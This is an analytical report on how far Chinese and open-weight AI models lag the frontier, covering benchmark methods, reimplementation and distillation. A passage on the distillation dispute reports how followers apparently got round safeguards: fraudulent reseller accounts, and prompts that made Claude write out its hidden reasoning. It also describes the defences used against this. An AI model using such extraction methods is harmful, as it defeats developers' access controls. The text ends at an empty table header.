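# Which frontier AI capabilities followers find hard to copy cheaply

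## What it means to match a frontier model, and how the lag is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Since about 2023 the term has mostly referred to large language models, which learn first from enormous amounts of text and then from practice problems. They can answer questions, write software and do mathematics. Many also work as agents, which means they use tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor over many steps.

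Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme. A headline score is a result on a well-known public benchmark, usually reported by the developer itself. Typically, one company posts a new best score, and some months later another posts a score close to it, often after spending far less. The first company is the leader and the second is the follower, but only for that ability at that date, so a company can lead in software and follow in mathematics.

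Most measurements of followers cover either Chinese models or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The two groups overlap heavily. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the US frontier models are closed. But OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. Estimates of the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag can therefore differ and both be correct.

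### Cost and delay

An ability resists cheap replication if matching it later still takes a large share of the money, time or hard-to-get inputs that it took the first time. By this measure, an ability that cost $1 billion to develop and that a follower can match for $50 million is cheap to replicate, but one that cost $10 million and would cost the next developer $8 million is not.

High cost and long delay often go together, and it is tempting to read one off the other. They do come apart, though. Epoch AI estimates how much computation went into training each model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums a chip performs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. No Chinese model passed it until May 2024, fourteen months later. Yet DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December and which was well past GPT-4's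 level, took about 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as much. The delay was long and the computing bill was small. (Some of the saving was general progress. Training methods improve every year, and by late 2024 OpenAI could presumably have rebuilt GPT-4 for less too.)

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looks like the opposite case. It matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, less than three months after o3's release, using an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training computation. That is more than seven times the estimate for GPT-5, a stronger model released a month later. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative and has none for o3, so outsiders can't tell what share of o3's cost xAI paid. Training computation is also only part of a model's cost, which includes failed runs, experiments, data and salaries.

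A low price to users is also different from a low cost to build. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared DeepSeek's later model V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of about the same ability. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Those figures cover only the cost of running the finished models.

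### Looking back and looking forward

"The gap" can refer to two different quantities. The lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, which is a matter of record apart from measurement error. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. This is a forecast, and it depends on assumptions about the follower's chips, staff and methods.

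The two measures of lag agree only if both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind, the leader gains 16 points a year and the follower gains 12. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago (8/16 of a year), but the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present level (8/12 of a year).

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag in two ways for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Both estimates used a provisional score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores jump from one release to the next, and no earlier frontier model had exactly Kimi K3's score. It fell between the scores of two OpenAI models released on 5 February and 5 March, which puts the lag between 4.4 and 5.3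 months. Fitting a trend line through each country's best models gave 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers the trend line, which depends less on individual release dates, but concedes that it would hide a real break in the trend if Kimi K3 were one.

For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, as the target. The Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score around 7 March 2027. The gap is eleven months if measured from Mythos Preview's launch, but a little under eight months if measured from Kimi K3's announcement. The 90% band on the crossing date runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, even with the target's score held fixed.

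### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Each of these calculations needs a common scale for comparing models from different years, and no single benchmark can provide one. Every 2023 model scores near zero on a test that is hard enough for a 2026 model, and every 2026 model scores near 100% on a test from 2023. Often two models have no test in common.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models that took different tests by linking benchmarks through the models they share. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's two results show how much harder the second benchmark is, so A and C can be compared. The first version linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models. The index that grew out of it covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

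Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A large jump in score on ARC-AGI can therefore reflect a fairly modest gain in capability.

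A computer program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. The fit does not use release dates or training computation, so a lag in the results cannot come from an assumption about time. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, it observed that a 5-point increase corresponded to about a doubling in the length of software task a model could complete.

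Converting a gap in points to months requires a definition of catching up, which headlines rarely mention. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To meet this test, the open-weight model had to come out ahead in at least 5% of re-runs of the fit on resampled scores. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months on the same data if the open-weight model's central estimate must be strictly higher than the frontier model's.

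News reports sometimes give a gap in benchmark scores without converting it into time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. That 2.3-point gap could represent two weeks of progress or ten months, depending on how quickly frontier models improved over that range of scores.

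### CAISI's model of ability and difficulty

CAISI uses a method similar to Epoch's. Both are based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. CAISI fits individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks and leaves out Epoch's slope parameter. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of θ − δ.

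CAISI also ran the tests itself, with the same agent software and controlled token budgets (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write). Epoch combines its own test runs with results from developers and independent leaderboards, so it covers many more models but under less uniform conditions.

In May 2026 CAISI published an ability score of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1260 for GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison. Every 400 points on this scale multiply the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, according to CAISI's July assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). The 460-point gap therefore means that GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the 95% range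 for that factor is about 11 to 18.

GPT-5.5 has fourteen times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a task, which does not mean it solves fourteen times as many tasks. Its predicted success rate is 61% on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, 93% on one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and 99% on one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 90% of the time.

The factor of 14 will not appear in an average over a whole benchmark either. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the two models scored 46% and 79%, an odds ratio of a little over 4. The ratio is smaller partly because a benchmark contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither does, which pull the averages together. Some of the difference may also be a sign that one number per model does not fit very well.

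### What a single ability score can hide

Ho and colleagues do not pretend otherwise. Ho and colleagues write that the assumption that one number captures a model's capabilities "is of course not the case", and defend it as the simplest thing to try first. Some of CAISI's results from May show what goes missing:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
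| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Ability score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

A buyer who needed help with mathematics could reasonably rank DeepSeek's model above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek's model is well behind at rewriting programs, and its overall ability score, which weights five domains equally, is 199 points lower. The size of the lag therefore depends on how the domains are weighted.

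When every model scores over 90% on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and two models that look equal on it may be far apart on harder problems of the same kind. Tests on which models still have room to improve provide better evidence of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than their overall capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. They call this weak evidence that the companies are aiming at different things. A follower with a narrow focus could fully match a frontier model on one skill and still get a low score on the general index, a limitation that Epoch AI acknowledges.

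Splitting the score by field helps somewhat, because a follower's lag can differ from one field to another. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. CAISI similarly placed GLM-5.2 level with a December 2025 model overall but with a February 2026 model on cyber tasks.

### Models the public has not seen

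All of these lags count from public releases, but developers have their models earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. Some models never get a general release. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too small partly for this reason, because the index covers only models with enough public results and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

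Withheld models widen the forward-looking gap immediately, because the best existing model is then stronger than the best public one. They lengthen the lag only if one of them passed the follower's current level before any public model did. In scaling01's calculation, adding Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's lag, because Kimi K3 was far below that level. The lag would be longer if it were measured from when OpenAI first had the models that Kimi K3 did match. OpenAI must have had them in some form before their release, but those dates are not public.

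A public lag is a lower bound on how far a follower's released model trails the best model in existence, which may be unreleased. It is a slightly less reliable bound on the gap between the two developers, because the follower may have an unreleased model too. scaling01 makes the plausible guess that US companies spend longer on safety testing before release, perhaps by a month. If so, the public lag would still understate the gap between developers.

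Government testers can sometimes evaluate models that the public indexes don't cover. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) included Mythos Preview in ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, the highest of the publicly released models in the comparison, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

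When leaders release the models they have, a follower's public ranking can drop even if its own model hasn't changed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later put the best Chinese model at 47 points on that index and the leader at 65, but Artificial Analysis had changed its mix of tests in the meantime, so some of that gap comes from the change in tests.

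## How followers copy, and what copying leaves out

A follower starts out knowing that the result is possible, which the leader had to find out. It can exploit this cheaply through reimplementation, where it works out roughly what the leader did and rebuilds it, or distillation, where it trains its own model on answers from the leader's model. Followers mix the two, and outsiders often can't tell how much of each went into a given model.

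### Rebuilding a known result

A follower that reimplements a rival's method saves mostly on the search for one that works. AI developers spend more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs, and many experiments fail. Once a rival's model clearly works, a follower can concentrate its staff and chips on the idea behind it. The follower usually also has hints from the rival's announcement, older papers or people who have changed jobs.

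The best-known case is o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which OpenAI released in preview on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI trained o1 to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a grader rewards successful attempts. OpenAI did not publish its training recipe and hid the intermediate steps from users, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

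R1 came close to o1 but did not match it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the gap at 12.1 points on a composite of reasoning benchmarks whose top score was 100. DeepSeek closed the gap with a revised R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1's preview.

Something similar happened in biology. In late 2020, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew the outline of its design, but not the exact architecture or training method, had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much computation, so the gap of about ten points may be due partly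 to the smaller training run and partly to details they had to guess.

Even with a perfect description of the method, a follower has to find out which details matter and train a new model, which might take three months while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), two Chinese developers, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that reading about others' results hasn't let them skip much of the experimentation. Leaders can also copy followers, and can do so more easily when followers publish their weights and methods. Epoch AI therefore doubts that reimplementation makes up for the leaders' roughly tenfold advantage in computing power.

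### Training on a stronger model's answers

To distil a model, a follower first writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, often hundreds of thousands of them. It sends these to the stronger model, the teacher, and collects the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it. Then it throws out the bad answers. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests, and another model can grade essays or advice. Finally, the follower fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the remaining answers, which means training it further to make it more likely to produce them.

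In the original and stricter form of distillation, the student model learns from the probability the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A rival that buys access to the teacher normally sees only its text output, which carries much less information per token.

The method had a poor reputation at first. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little or not at all on automatic tests of knowledge and coding, except on the kinds of question that the imitation data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style without much of its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers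 would do better to build stronger base models, which are general models that have not yet been fine-tuned.

By 2025 the base models were much stronger, and the teacher's answers could include pages of worked reasoning. DeepSeek took about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning on problems in mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on them. Epoch AI estimates the training set at 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the largest set in the 2023 study. It compares the results as follows:

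| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token. R1 has 671 billion in total.)

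The largest student came within about seven points of its teacher, R1, on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, but its 33.8% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The MATH score alone would therefore overstate how well distillation into a tiny model works.

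DeepSeek also tried applying large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's answers. According to its own paper on R1 (2025), the model scored 47.0% on AIME with this method, compared with 72.6% with distillation. So for a fairly small model, copying a good teacher was both cheaper and better than learning by trial and error. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing level of ability might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

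How much computing distillation saves depends on the test. On MATH alone, the distilled Qwen models look as good as ordinary models with at least hundreds of times more pre-training computation (Epoch AI says "multiple orders of magnitude"). On GPQA, the saving is several-fold. Epoch calls the evidence for savings on ability across many subjects "shoddy". Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models, including their output probabilities, so an outsider with only their text should expect to do somewhat worse.

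Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the cost of broad ability several-fold, probably less than tenfold, and cuts the cost of a narrow ability by far more. If that is right, a follower can reach a good score in one subject much more cheaply, but the proportional saving shrinks as it targets more subjects.

### Why imitation weakens over long tasks

All of these tests consist of questions with a single answer, but an agent that repairs a large program may take hundreds of steps, and each step changes what it faces next. The transcripts a student learns from show the situations its teacher got into. When the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it ends up in a situation the transcripts don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

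Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell gave this problem its standard mathematical treatment in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step adds a penalty of 1, and the student errs with probability ε per step in the situations its teacher meets. The total extra penalty can then grow in proportion to εT², because the student has T chances to make a first mistake and that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. The paper's remedy is to let the student act, ask the teacher what the student should have done in the situations it reached, train on those corrections and repeat. The extra penalty then grows only in proportion to εT, provided that recovering from a single mistake never adds more than some fixed amount.

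In the worst case, a student that errs once in a thousand steps never recovers from its first mistake, and every later step is wasted. Such a student wastes about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 368 in a 1,000-step task. A student with the same error rate that recovers after one bad step wastes an average of 0.1 steps on the shorter task and 1 on the longer one. Making the task ten times longer therefore multiplies the wasted steps by about 75 for the first student and by 10 for the second.

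The εT² figure is an upper bound, and real students can do much better. Language models can reread their own work and notice errors, and a teacher's transcripts often show it recovering from its own mistakes. Correction doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The theorem also doesn't give the size of ε, which falls with more data and a stronger student. Because the result is about a training method, it applies equally to a leader that trains only on transcripts, and a follower can avoid it by training differently. How followers perform on long tasks is an empirical question, covered in the section on long autonomous tasks.

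Training differently mostly means using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at Ai2, credits much of the followers' pace to constant distillation from the best closed models. He thinks distillation matters less now, because the later stages of training depend more on a model's own experience than on a strong teacher model. Elsewhere he has said that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to carry out for itself.

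I think the argument is mostly right, but it draws the line between distillation and reinforcement learning too sharply.

Followers can use a strong model for parts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme and using the grades as the reward. It also describes followers using Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. This saves followers some expensive human work, but they still have to run millions of attempts on their own chips, in training environments they have to build or buy. They also need continuing access to the grader, whereas a follower that only wants transcripts can collect them once.

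### The dispute over distillation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It said they reached Claude through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. According to Anthropic, MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, and moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

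Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, payment patterns and account details that in some cases matched named staff. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

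The numbers grew over the summer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers cases up to August. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) summarises its counts, which stand here beside those from February:

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
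| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days, June to July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days, March to April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

Some of the methods had also changed. According to unwire.hk, Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests to Claude from people using outside coding tools. If so, both companies were getting Claude's answers to real customers' problems, which are hard to invent. A seventh company, SenseTime, bought Claude transcripts from data suppliers.

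Two days before that report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation officially in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies and allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also object that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it took.

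Some of the advisory's details do not fit the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, many months after R1, so the original R1 cannot have learned from either. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later revisions. The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, which left time for some late fine-tuning but hardly enough to build a large model around the data.

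In a statement of 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the US accusation baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It added that US developers had disclosed using the technique on Chinese models. The ministry was defending the practice more than denying that it took place. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

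US companies also train models on each other's output. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had done this with OpenAI's output.

It seems safe to conclude that large-scale distillation happened, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped. A count of exchanges measures how much data a follower collected, but gives little indication of how good its model would have been without that data. Using a rule of thumb of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what the R1 distillation used. By the same rule, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what the R1 distillation used. MiniMax's data could matter a great deal to the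 later stages of training, while DeepSeek's probably matters less unless the company used it for something unusually valuable, such as grading.

### Hidden reasoning, blocked accounts and restricted release

Leading developers have several ways to make distillation harder. The oldest is to hide the model's reasoning and show only the answer or a summary. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, so a student model learns very little without the reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens and shows how to solve the problem.

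Followers have tried to recover the reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Alibaba reportedly added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude put its reasoning into the visible text. A reconstruction only has to lead a student model to right answers, even if it differs from what the original model did. Where a program can check the answers, the follower can discard the reconstructions that fail.

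Anthropic's newer defences mainly target this kind of extraction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that they have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The French site KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes how they work. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read reasoning that newer ones produced, so an attacker can't get an old model to reproduce it. Two classifiers check for attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic also links suspicious accounts to one another and sometimes bans a whole network within two hours of a campaign's start. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

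Anthropic itself measured the 90 to 99% cut in extracted reasoning tokens, on its own platform. Whether that is enough depends on how many tokens the follower was extracting before. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens. A 99% cut would leave 15 billion, still more than three times the R1 set. The 10,000-token figure is a crude rule of thumb, and not all of those tokens would be reasoning. Still, a large campaign could evidently extract enough even after a large cut, while a smaller one might not.

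Followers can also switch to a different teacher model. unwire.hk reports that Z.ai first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills and, when Anthropic tightened its protections, switched to distilling Claude Opus 4.6, a February model that was by then several months old. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies recommend producing a similar effect deliberately, by quietly routing suspected distillers to weaker models or limiting how deeply the model reasons for them. These defences work better if every leading developer adopts them, since a follower shut out of Claude may still be able to use GPT or Gemini.

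Restricted release is a stronger barrier, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable, the version for the general public. For most of that time, ordinary customers, and distillers posing as them, had no access to a model that capable. A leader that waits four months before a general release can delay any follower that depends on distillation by up to four more months. It also gives up four months of sales, which is presumably why most models eventually get a general release.

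Hiding a model's reasoning and restricting its release do little to stop followers from reimplementing it. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the first day, but DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. DeepSeek could do this because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lets a model develop its own reasoning. These barriers should therefore delay followers longest in work that no program can grade, such as legal advice or the judgement calls in a long project, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

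### Gaps that open and close

If followers can always rebuild a method eventually, the gap should widen when a leader finds something new and narrow as they work it out. Cloutier and colleagues argue that this has happened three times with open models. They divide recent history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match a closed model from the start of each era.

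In the first era, the model to match was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered to developers in March 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed it in July 2024, nearly 17 months later. In the reasoning era, closing the gap took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. One analysis concludes that the time followers need to catch up halves with each era.

There are only three data points, and the third depends on which model counts as the opener. In the same analysis, GLM-5.2 passes GPT-5.2 after six months, and a drop from eight and a half months to six is less than a third. The authors also warn that developers can train for public benchmarks. Kimi K3 may be ahead of Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

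Lambert sees no such acceleration. In February 2026 he put the gap at a steady six months or so and thought a future lag of six to nine months was most likely. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match a fixed target, while Lambert compares followers with leaders who keep improving. Leaders have also sped up. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average interval between major closed releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the time followers took to close the gap in each era by that era's release interval gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Followers now match the opening model much sooner, but by then the leaders have released about as many newer models as before.

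A leading closed developer started each of the three eras. This fits Epoch AI's view that reimplementation and distillation help a developer catch up, but that only inventing something new gives it a chance to overtake. Lambert doesn't rule out an open model taking the lead, but he thinks that would require a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold fall in training costs. He thinks such an innovation is most likely to come from China, because its laboratories build openly on each other's work.

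## Whether followers match headline scores or the full range of abilities

Several measurements of followers' lag on single skills appeared in 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks. The table compares these measurements with estimates of the overall lag.

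| Measure | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Best open-weight model with closed frontier, January to May average | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | Open-weight models with closed models | about 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
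| CAISI, five domains | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US frontier | about 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed frontier | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with US frontier | 1.2 to 1.6 months (2.9 by trend line) |

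For GLM-5.2, CAISI's rows show the months between the release of the matching US model and GLM-5.2's release on 16 June. The best open-weight models in this period were Chinese, so CAISI and Epoch AI were measuring mostly the same followers.

Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight differ partly because they measure the lag differently. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Epoch counts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the follower, which can fall months after the matching model's release. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an index score of 151.6. GPT-5, at 150.0, was 8.4 months old by then. Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, was only five months old, so the frontier had been above Kimi K2.6's level for at least that long. Both figures are correct measures of Kimi K2.6's lag.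 The counting method doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because CAISI also got roughly eight months by fitting trend lines through each country's best models.

Epoch's figures suggest that followers lag further in cybersecurity than they do overall, while CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the reverse. Neither supports a firm conclusion. Epoch's two figures come from different months, and under its stricter rule the overall lag was already six months, which nearly closes the difference. The frontier also jumped in the meantime. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability it had ever observed. In June, GLM-5.2 reached the level just below that jump, which gave it a short lag. Until a follower gets past the jump, the lag grows by a month every month. A follower's cyber skills can therefore go from a relative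 strength to a relative weakness within a few months without getting any worse.

News coverage of the same skill was more favourable to the followers. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks of safety work, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as closing in on the US frontier. This description fits a lag of six or seven months if the models improved slowly over those months, but AISI's account of April suggests they didn't.

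### A public and a private test of programming

The clearest evidence that headline scores overstate followers' abilities comes from two programming tests that CAISI ran on the same models. In SWE-bench Verified, a public test, a model receives the code of a popular open-source project, such as Django or matplotlib, and a user's report of a fault, and has to fix the fault. In PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI then runs hidden test cases on the new version.

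GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, less than six points below GPT-5.5's 81.0%, but it was 36 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench. Comparing points is slightly unfair because scores bunch together near the top of a scale, and comparing odds allows for this. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2's odds of success were about 3.0 to 1 and GPT-5.5's were about 4.3 to 1, a ratio of 1.4. The table gives ratios calculated the same way for other US models. The scores for Opus 4.6 come from CAISI's May evaluation and the others from July.

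| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, SWE-bench | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
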